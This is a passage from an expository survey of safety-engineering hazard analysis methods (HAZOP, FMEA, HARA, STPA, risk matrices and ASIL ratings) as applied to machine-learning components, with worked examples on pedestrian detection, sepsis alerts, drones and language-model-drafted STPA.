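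Czarnecki and Kuwajima modify the tree so that its nodes are patterns of error over time. They start from a dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, such as an interruption in braking, and use models of the car and the road to calculate the weakest condition on the detector's errors that would produce it. The condition might be that the detector fails to detect an obstacle for more than a certain total time during the approach. Engineers can then set a limit on how often this pattern may occur. Testers can define and count the event at which the tree ends, though the tree still cannot show why the network makes the errors.

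### Hazard and operability study

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with an operational function, and lists the attributes of each node. The team then combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "other than" or "early" to identify possible deviations. In a chemical plant, for example, combining "more" with "flow" gives the deviation of too much liquid in a pipe. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, hazards and mitigations.

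Czarnecki and Kuwajima use guide words to find dangerous deviations in a car's automatic speed control. The first four rows below are theirs, and the last three illustrate the same procedure one level down, on the detector's reports.

| Applied to | Guide word | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | No | The car stops braking when it should brake | It hits the vehicle ahead |
| Braking | Less | The car brakes too little | It hits the vehicle ahead |
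| Braking | More | The car brakes too hard | The vehicle behind hits it |
| Acceleration | More | The car accelerates too much | It hits the vehicle ahead |
| Detector's report | No | A pedestrian is missing | The car does not brake |
| Detector's report | Part of | The outline covers only the visible half of a person behind a parked car | The system misjudges the person's position |
| Detector's report | Other than | The network takes a pedestrian for another kind of object | The car does not brake |

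Guide words help a team find cases it might otherwise miss, such as a half-hidden person. But the results depend heavily on who is on the team. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations grows very quickly if the team considers too many deviations or goes into too much detail.

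HAZOP also rests on the assumption that problems arise only when a system departs from its design intent. The intent of a learned component is not fully written down, so the team has to compare the detector's output with what is actually on the road. The intended behaviour may itself be dangerous. SMIRK always brakes at full power, as its designers intended, even if a lorry is following closely. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore examine whether the specified behaviour is safe, as well as looking for deviations from it.

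### Situation analysis in automotive risk assessment

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to find out how dangerous a misbehaving vehicle would be. They list the ways the vehicle could misbehave and, in the situation analysis, the road and traffic situations in which it might do so. A misbehaviour combined with a situation in which it could cause harm is a hazardous event. They rate each event for severity, for exposure (how often the situation occurs) and for controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm), and use the ratings to set an integrity level.

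Borg and colleagues held a HARA workshop with people from all their organisations and identified two categories of hazard:

| Hazard | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to start emergency braking | Very high, with a high risk of death | High, because the driver can brake |
| Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes when it should not | High, and possibly fatal | Very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking |

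The ratings are reasonable in general but can change with the situation. In daylight, an attentive driver will probably brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK has missed. At dusk, the driver may also fail to see a pedestrian whose dark coat hides them from the camera, and the hazard is then much less controllable than its rating in the table. Ghost braking may only alarm the driver on an empty road, but it could cause a fatal collision if a lorry is close behind.

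Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate conditions that affect whether a misbehaviour leads to harm from conditions that affect the system's inputs, to decide which details of a situation belong in the analysis. Road friction affects only the harm, an obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, and an obstacle's presence affects both. A team can complete a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) using only the conditions that affect harm, so it can ignore the network. The analysis then leaves out details such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, which may be why the car failed to brake.

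### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

The car failed to detect the woman in the dark coat because of a functional insufficiency, which falls under ISO 21448. If the camera's cable had come loose instead, the system would have deviated from its specified behaviour, which is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that ISO 21448, published in 2022, defines the "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

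Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means the designers asked for the wrong thing, such as a detection range too short for the roads the car will drive on. A performance insufficiency means the component does not do its job well enough, as when a detector misses too many obstacles.

An insufficiency can be present all the time without doing any damage. Its triggering condition is the set of circumstances that activate it and so lead to a dangerous output. Here that might be a combination of dusk, a dark coat and the shadow between two vans. A brake hose wears and becomes more likely to burst as it ages, but an unchanged network that misses the woman in a particular image would miss her in that image on the car's first day and ten years later. Engineers therefore have to search through inputs rather than count hours of use.

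The boundary between the two standards is somewhat blurry. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* counts defects in the training set as faults specific to machine learning. If annotators forgot to label people in dark coats, one engineer could call the result a fault and another a performance insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider both standards to address component insufficiencies, but find ISO 26262's coverage of AI components inadequate. A team that treats the standards as separate checklists could therefore leave a case like the missing labels out of both.

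Suppliers often develop a component without knowing which car it will go into. ISO 21448 lets a supplier make assumptions about the component's use and derive from them how often each insufficiency may occur. The supplier documents these assumptions and the triggering conditions it has found, and the carmaker still has to check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* applies this approach to a trajectory planner, and the analysis led to a better architecture and more precise specifications.

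### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the team knows about them, which gives four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A person in a bright jacket at noon, whom the detector finds in tests | A situation nobody has considered, in which the detector happens to work |
| **Unsafe** | A person in a dark coat at dusk, whom the detector misses in tests | A person carrying a surfboard, whom the detector would miss, before anyone has thought of testing this |

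The team tries to shrink both unsafe areas. It first analyses hazards and triggering conditions, then runs verification tests on the dangerous scenarios it knows about. If the risk is too high, it changes the function, for example by adding a sensor or restricting the operational design domain to daylight. During validation, the team looks for dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed. Once a scenario is known, the team can deal with it.

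FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and HARA can all identify previously unknown scenarios, but none of them shows how many remain unknown. According to Borg and colleagues, the validation step ends with an estimate of how likely the vehicle is to encounter an unknown scenario that leads to dangerous behaviour, and the team accepts the system only if that residual risk is small enough. A long hazard table can't replace this estimate, because its length may depend more on how much effort the team put into the search than on how many dangers exist on the road.

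### HILLS: a HAZOP on three levels

Several researchers have tried to extend the established methods into the learned component or the process that produces it. Qi and colleagues designed HILLS, which applies HAZOP separately to the whole system, to the development of the learned component and to the network's internals. They tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to find its dock. These are three of their rows:

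| Level | Node and deviation | Hazard or latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier: no action | Erratic trajectory | No data from the sensor | A backup acoustic guidance system |
| Development | Labelling: wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling | Sanity check on the labels |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction: wrong extraction | Loss of information from the images | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image data | Check whether the network needs the layer |

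Problems at the lower two levels are called "latent" hazards because they cannot cause an accident directly. Qi and colleagues redefined some old guide words. For example, "less" now means too little data instead of too little water. They also introduced "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. For larger networks, the analyst groups layers into blocks.

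The development level is the most useful addition. An ordinary HAZOP can end with "misclassification" as a cause, but HILLS leads the team on to mislabelled or missing data, which people can check. The innermost level is much weaker. Its rows connect general design choices with general results such as "wrong outputs", and none explains why the vehicle would misjudge a particular dock. Unlike a pump, a neural network layer does not have a separate, known function.

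Connecting the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest that deviations with the same guide word on different levels may be related, so that "no localisation" could explain "no action". They concede that this works only if experts choose identical guide words, and that the choice is subjective. As an alternative, they propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities, but the probabilities in their example are only illustrative. They also don't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so we don't know how many extra hazards it finds.

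### FMEA for machine learning

An FMEA needs parts or steps with definite functions. A network lacks such parts, but its development does have steps. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, therefore analyse training the way a car factory analyses an assembly line. They divide it into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and provide a template already filled with possible failures and controls. For example:

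| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Collection takes so long that the data are out of date, for instance because the season has changed | Set limits on place, season and conditions |
| Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise the cleaning procedure |
| Preprocess data | Incorrect scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the construction of input features |
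| Validate model | The test set derives from data used in development and makes the model look more reliable than it is | Collect an independent test set |

For SMIRK's detector, such a table could lead a team to notice that it had requested no images taken at dusk. The causes listed are things people did or failed to do, so people can correct them. But some of the suggested controls are a poor match for the failures. Automating feature construction will not necessarily correct bad scaling, and the control suggested for choosing the wrong algorithm is better tuning of that algorithm's settings. A team that treats the template as a checklist could apply a suggested control without removing the problem.

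A flawless training process also does not prove that the finished detector is good enough. The 2025 paper presents ML FMEA as one part of a wider safety case and says that a proof of concept is still needed. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, report applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They add a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards of the whole system before looking at the training process. Without this step, nobody would have established which of the model's errors are dangerous. They also add a step for constructing the ground truth, the correct answers used in training, and provide new rating criteria, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning.

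Other variants focus more on the component. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) examines a pedestrian detector's classes of error, the insufficiencies behind them, their causes and possible measures. It recommends that engineers also work backwards from failures found during validation to their causes. The AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is broader and includes human and organisational processes, attacks, and planning failures in AI agents. It also links each failure mode to observable signals, which would help a team detect a failure even when it cannot find the cause.

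In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge that realistic hazard analysis is feasible for AI systems with a specific function, though it may require new or revised methods. The hazards of a general-purpose model are much harder to list than those of a pedestrian detector, because analysts would have to consider every task and setting in which someone might use the model.

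### Why AI teams seldom use these methods

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who work with complex systems or teach the subject, including the safety lead of a large autonomous-vehicle company. All eight thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries. Elsewhere, teams had little incentive to spend time on them, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about a hazard could make them culpable.

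The methods also did not suit the way the teams worked. Software changed so often that analyses were out of date as soon as they were finished. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, which made it hard to trace a hazard through successive versions. Some analysts did not understand the algorithms well enough to divide the system into components. Others were left out of the discussion, including a designer whose colleagues excluded him "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

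Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about managing social and ethical risks with FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in the commands and feedback between parts of a system. The participants liked the structure of both methods but doubted that they could list every failure mode or quantify likelihood. They also said that companies would have to change their incentives before engineers would do the work. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

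These studies are better evidence that AI teams rarely use the methods than of how well the methods work. Participants in the larger study had no background in safety engineering and received roughly five minutes of explanation of each method. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people to recruit eight participants, and suspect that fear of liability put some off. Neither study measured whether teams that analyse hazards build safer products.

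To make hazard analysis easier, Martelaro and colleagues suggest using card games, such as "What Could Go Wrong?" for autonomous vehicles, to start discussions that can lead into a formal analysis. They also want tools that fit into ordinary software development and support continual review.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, for much of the listing in a modified STPA of an example application that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the application, 145 losses those groups could suffer and 1,159 hazards that could lead to the losses. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 distinct ones under human supervision.

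The analysis takes little effort, which removes one common excuse for skipping it. The number of hazards found does not measure its quality, though, and developers still had to judge which ones mattered. One of the 50 hazards was that the application might recommend trails in hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues went on to design controls for three others: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard and no way for users to withdraw consent.

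## Finding hazards by control structure

FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP all start from something going wrong, such as a failed part or a value that departs from the design intent. Some accidents begin without any such failure or deviation. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent failures to unanticipated interactions among components that were working correctly, sometimes set off by a small fault. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes and the 2008 banking collapse. Engineers often miss such interactions because they draw the system boundary around the machine and its immediate users and leave out the wider organisation.

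*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land on its thrusters. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal. The computer registers that the craft is on the ground and disables the thrusters, as it should after a landing. The craft crashes. The sensors detected a real movement and the computer followed its rule, so an engineer could examine each part for failures and find none.

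System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to catch accidents like this one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it. The method treats safety as a control problem. Losses occur when the people, software and organisations controlling a process do not keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken.

### The steps, worked through for a sepsis alert

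*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed a warning system under development in the Netherlands to predict sepsis in premature infants before a clinician would suspect it. The system uses linear regression, a very simple kind of learned model, and the clinician still makes the decisions. The walk-through below uses this setting, with some details added for illustration.

The analysts begin by listing losses, meaning anything of value that the people affected cannot accept losing. Losses are broader than harm, so for the sepsis alert they include wasted staff time and a breach of patient privacy as well as an infant's death. The analysts then list hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that an infant with sepsis is going untreated. The analysts reverse this hazard to get a first safety constraint,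 that infants with sepsis must receive treatment in time.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with control actions running downwards and feedback running upwards. The clinician controls the infant's treatment by ordering tests and antibiotics, and gets feedback from symptoms, laboratory results and the model's alert. Hospital managers control the clinician through protocols. The developers control the model by choosing its data and its alert threshold. Every controller has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its picture of the process it controls. A clinician's process model is a set of beliefs. For the lander's computer, it was a stored value for whether the lander was on the ground.

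The analysts then take each control action and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. There are four:

| How the action is unsafe | Example: antibiotic treatment |
|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician does not treat an infant who has sepsis |
| Wrongly given | The clinician treats an infant who does not have sepsis and risks side effects for no benefit |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The clinician starts treatment only once the infection is severe |
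| Given for the wrong duration | The clinician stops treatment before the infection has cleared |

The context is essential because withholding antibiotics is right for a healthy infant but dangerous for a sick one. A complete entry therefore includes the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard.

The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct one might not have its effect. Suppose the hospital requires the model to flag at least 85 of every 100 infants who develop sepsis, and in use it flags 88. The protocol tells clinicians to order a blood test for every flagged infant. One of the 12 unflagged infants becomes slightly listless. Before the hospital had the system, the clinician would have ordered a test on that sign alone, but now the clinician takes the absence of an alert as evidence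 that the infant is well, and waits. The model meets its specification, the display works and the clinician follows the protocol, but the infant gets antibiotics too late.

An audit of the model would not reveal this. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that the audit could find the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable even when a clinician makes a wrong diagnosis by misreading the alert or trusting it too much.

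Finally, the analysts turn the scenarios into more specific constraints. Here, a clinician who sees signs of sepsis must order a test whether or not the alert has sounded. The hospital must also report missed cases to the developers, who otherwise get no feedback about them. Each constraint traces back through a scenario and an unsafe action to a loss, so a reviewer can see why it exists.

STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions. With four types of loss scenario for each, the team would have 320 scenarios to write and maintain.

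### What the method can find in a learned component

STPA suits AI-enabled systems partly because analysts don't have to identify failure modes inside the neural network, as they would to fill in the cause column of an FMEA. They can draw the whole network as one box in the control structure, and need to know only what it receives, what it sends out and who acts on the result.

The diagram can also include people and organisations, and show changes in who is in charge. A sepsis alert that clinicians may ignore is one source of feedback among several, but if the hospital orders them to follow it, the model in effect controls the clinicians, and the analysts have to examine its outputs as control actions. The same software can therefore have different hazards in two hospitals.

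Safeguards go into the diagram too. Hong and colleagues had proposed a monitoring dashboard for their hiking application. When they examined it as part of the control structure, they found nothing to ensure that an operator would look at it regularly or keep responding after too many notifications.

STPA does not show which inputs will cause a neural network to fail. In the example of the woman in the dark coat whom the car's camera network fails to detect at dusk, an STPA of the car readily identifies the unsafe control action, not braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path. It also identifies the loss scenario, in which the system's process model shows an empty road because the network detected nobody. But it does not identify dusk or dark coats as causes. An engineer could study how the lander's legs unfold and work out what would trigger a false touchdown signal, whereas a team using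 a neural network has to search for the dangerous inputs by testing. STPA can still make that search more efficient because it identifies which wrong outputs would matter and in what circumstances.

### A trial on a learned drone controller

The difficulty is greatest when a single network does everything from reading the sensors to moving the controls. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, and the trained agent may have no separate parts for perception, planning and steering. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission, rather than the controller, into phases, lists the unsafe actions in each, and looks for loss scenarios by experiment.

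They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest. Its mission had three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, the unsafe actions were failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there was none, reacting too late, and reacting with too little force. They trained the agent for 20 million time steps and then had it fly around a single tree in increasing wind:

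| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They classified this problem as wrong duration, the Handbook's fourth type, although that type does not mention strength. Learned controllers often output a quantity, such as a thrust or a dose, so analysts have to include "too much" and "too little" somewhere in the table.

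After the trial, the team added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet published the results of retraining. They call the original agent safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to accept because the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres even in still air, which their own list counts as a hazard. They also ran only 20 flights in each of the three scenarios whose flight paths they show. A drone that crashes on one flight in ten would still complete 20 flights without a crash about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

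It is also unclear how much STPA contributed. An ordinary robustness test with a fan setting in the simulator would have found the weakness in wind, and the study has no comparison with a team that used such a test. STPA's more distinctive contribution is the hazard list, because it makes the close passes count as a problem even when the success rate is 100 percent.

### Trials on systems built around people

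*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) covers a system in which people do much of the controlling. MammoBot is a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold patients themselves because of the radiation. The team worked with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives to divide the procedure into eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

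The analysts first applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP with five guide words, to every stage, then used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient is stable, or approve a planned arm movement without reviewing its safety margins. A patient might move too early or fail to mention discomfort. These errors clustered in the stages where the robot determines the patient's posture and moves its arms. Many hazards came only from bad timing or a wrong idea of what the robot was doing, with no broken component.

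Stefanakos and colleagues used the results to rewrite their requirements. The original version required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command in under one second. In the revised version, the robot may carry out a command only when start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies after those checks. The original limit, which had looked like a safety feature, would also have made the robot quick to obey a premature command. The team also added requirements, including a waiting period after any change of posture. They made these changes at the design stage, so there is no evidence yet about how many errors the changes prevent.

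STPA can also find hazards that don't involve moving machinery. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) applied it to the risk scores that many US states use in monitoring prescriptions. A learned model calculates each patient's score, which physicians and pharmacists check before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. Jatho and colleagues found such scores in the programmes of 27 of the 51 jurisdictions they checked (the states and the District of Columbia).

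Jatho and colleagues' main finding is that the programmes aim to reduce addiction and prevent overdoses, but the score is optimised to target drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. This helps patients only if less diversion leads to fewer deaths. After tracing the control loops, they concluded that reducing diversion could instead increase deaths. For example, a patient who cannot get a prescription because of a high score might turn to street drugs. A more accurate model would not remove this hazard, and could worsen it by making the denial of drugs more effective.

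The same group also analysed a face-recognition system used in criminal justice. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, both analyses revealed previously unrecognised social and technical hazards. The analysts had no direct access to the prescription system or to the police version of the face-recognition system, and worked from manuals, patents, testimony and similar documents. From these they could examine who relies on a score and for what purpose, but could not determine how often either system is wrong.

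Rismani, Dobbe and Moon turned their own experience into a guide for AI teams called PHASE. Besides the sepsis alert, they analysed an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning and the use of image generators for storyboards. The guide keeps STPA's four steps but adapts each of them:

| Step | Adaptation in PHASE |
|---|---|
| Losses and boundaries | Include social losses, such as loss of privacy or diversity; draw boundaries around the processes of developing and using the model |
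| Control structure | Let a component be a controller in one context and a controlled process in another |
| Unsafe control actions | Look for malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams |
| Loss scenarios | Add changes in the model's abilities, through retraining, updates or wider use, that outpace its safeguards |

Including development in the analysis matters because developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the network learns from them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) likewise extends the analysis to the data, training and deployment stages. In the PHASE case studies, there was often no feedback loop between the people who built a dataset and the people who later trained a model on it. Without one, nobody is in a position to notice that the data lack a certain kind of patient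 and ask for more data.

PHASE has had only light testing. The lead author did all three analyses, then checked them against the literature and with experts, and students on a graduate course tried the guide. The PHASE paper also acknowledges that a diagram of control and feedback represents some relationships poorly, such as colleagues making a decision together.

### Language models as drafters

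Since much of the labour in STPA consists of filling in a large and regular table, several groups have given the job to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues supplied GPT-4o with a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, together with lists of losses and hazards, all from the Handbook. The model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which annotators familiar with STPA then rated:

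| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Two earlier studies found that about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct. The improvement may be real, since the earlier work that Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe used an older model that could not take a diagram as input. But the score for loss scenarios is too generous. The hazard list included examples from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed such hazards. One reads, in full, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite's communications do not affect whether an aircraft's brakes work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues caution that the Handbook's examples may have been in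 the model's training data.

In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tool for a security version of STPA and tried it on five medical devices. They report 95.3 percent accuracy for the attack scenarios it generated, but a language model graded them, which raises similar doubts. The tool also searched for known software vulnerabilities relevant to each device, and 63.2 percent of those it returned were correct. If an engineer accepted the list without checking it, more than a third of the entries to follow up would be irrelevant.

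These figures measure how much of the output is good, but not how much is missing. Omissions are the greater danger in a hazard analysis because a reviewer can delete a bad entry but may never think of a missing one. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, come closer to measuring omissions. They had their STPA tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles it recovered. A strong pair of models recovered 26, and a weaker pair 15. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, so they probably omit less. However, the test is lenient because Tetteh and colleagues wrote the list of principles themselves and detected each one by searching for characteristic wording.

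They also describe errors that language models typically make, such as citing safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and writing constraints that nobody could test, like "the system should be safe". The tool checks for these errors automatically and will not produce a report for distribution until an engineer has fixed them or recorded a reason for overriding the check.

To prevent omissions, the tool creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe action for every control action of every controller. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Across models from five vendors, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The weak point is the control structure, which the model draws up freely. If it leaves out the night nurse, for example, the table has no slots for the night nurse's actions but still looks full. An expert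 reviewer should therefore spend more time on the control structure than on the table. Raeisdanaei and colleagues avoid this risk by having engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure, and by asking them to add their own entries to the model's.

### Whether the list is complete

Supporters of STPA make strong claims for its coverage. According to 2018 slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, STPA finds every scenario that traditional methods find, plus others. The trials on AI-enabled systems do not establish whether this is true. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the same process for developing image generators, and both methods uncovered failures and hazards with social and ethical consequences. The mammography study used SHARD for technical faults and STPA for human errors, so it did not compare the two methods on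 the same type of problem.

Even experts leave things out of small examples. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had a language model check which hazards in the Handbook could lead to which losses, and it flagged a missing link in the radiation-therapy example. The Handbook lists unnecessary exposure of a non-patient as a hazard and physical injury to a non-patient as a loss, but does not connect them.

Who is on the team also affects what it finds. Jatho and colleagues write that an STPA depends on the experts who take part "much more so than a conventional safety analysis effort". Their prescription team had five machine-learning researchers, one STPA expert and one sociologist, and they credit the sociologist with improving both their analyses. A team of only engineers might have accepted drug diversion as a sensible target.

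Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several different analysts work on the same system and compare their lists. The overlap can even give a rough estimate of what everyone missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is

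N = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

The two teams have listed 70 different hazards, so about 30 remain to be found. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

Someone also has to decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. The first version of the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controllers. A later version matched entries by shared words, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. If the reviewers in the example recognised only 10 of the 20 shared hazards, their estimate of the total number of hazards would double to 200.

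*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal layout for loss scenarios, which can make gaps easier to see and is partly meant to let reviewers check the scenarios for completeness. But this check can show only that the analysts have covered everything in their diagram, not that the diagram includes every person, machine and organisation that matters, or that no unimagined situation will arise. Experiments do not settle these questions either, and Senczyszyn and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee to find every loss scenario. No method can therefore certify that a hazard list is complete, although the safety argument in the runway study would require this.

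A partial list can still improve the design. Hong and colleagues argue that many harms developers call unforeseeable are ones nobody had tried to foresee. A team that finds half of these harms before release can prevent that half. A good constraint can also protect against causes that are not on the list. For example, MammoBot's waiting period before an X-ray guards against a case the analysts had considered, in which a patient misunderstands an instruction and moves, but it works equally well if the patient moves because of a sneeze.

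## Ranking hazards and setting the required rigour

A team with 50 hazards has to decide which to tackle first and how much proof it needs that each one is under control. Engineers rank the hazards with a risk matrix or a score. They set the amount of proof by assigning an integrity level, a grade that determines how rigorously they must develop and check a function. Both methods define risk as probability times severity, and for a learned component the probability is harder to estimate than the severity.

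### Risk matrices and priority scores

Engineers can often place a hazard in a rough band, such as "remote" or "critical", when they can't put a number on it. A risk matrix turns two such bands into a grade. This is the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, with the standard's example figures for probability and financial loss:

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic (a death, or $10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (less) |
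|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Yu and colleagues present the risk matrix as an illustration of the formula, with the highest grades where probability times severity is highest, but the bands are too wide for the grades to follow that product reliably. The "remote" band covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so two catastrophic hazards can share a grade even if one is hundreds of times more likely.

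The grades can even rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one remote hazard has a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss, and another has a 900 in a million chance of causing a $9 million loss. The first has an expected loss of $20 and is graded Serious, while the second has an expected loss of $8,100 and is graded only Medium. An organisation may have good reasons to give disasters more weight than the formula does, but those reasons can't justify this result, because the two losses are nearly the same size.

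The grade also depends on how finely the team divides its list of hazards. A single entry for "misses a pedestrian", with a probability of 1 in 200, is graded High. If the team splits it into ten equally likely entries by clothing, light and posture, each has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and is graded only Serious, although the car is as dangerous as before. This matters more now that language models can list over a thousand hazards in a few minutes. A team that uses a matrix should group related entries before grading them, and check the total risk separately.

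In an FMEA, the priority number does the ranking:

priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three ratings. A 10 for detection means that existing controls would almost certainly not catch the failure. A missed pedestrian rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 60, while an annoying false chime rated 3, 6 and 5 scores 90 and ranks higher. The product has no clear meaning because the ratings only show order, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not twice as bad in any measurable sense. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the product in their joint FMEA handbook with a table of high, medium and low priorities that gives the most weight to severity.

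For a neural network, the occurrence and detection ratings can also be wrong for the same reason. If a team has no images taken at dusk, its tests will show few missed pedestrians, so the team will rate occurrence low. It will also trust those tests to catch the problem, so it will rate detection low too, and the same gap in the data will have reduced the priority number twice.

### An automotive integrity level, with and without a driver

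Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 avoid the question of how often a component fails. They suppose that the vehicle has already misbehaved, and rate severity, exposure and controllability on these scales:

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% could |
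| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

The standard sets the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) with a lookup table that matches the sum S + E + C. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, the least strict level, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. A rating of zero on any scale also means that no ASIL applies.

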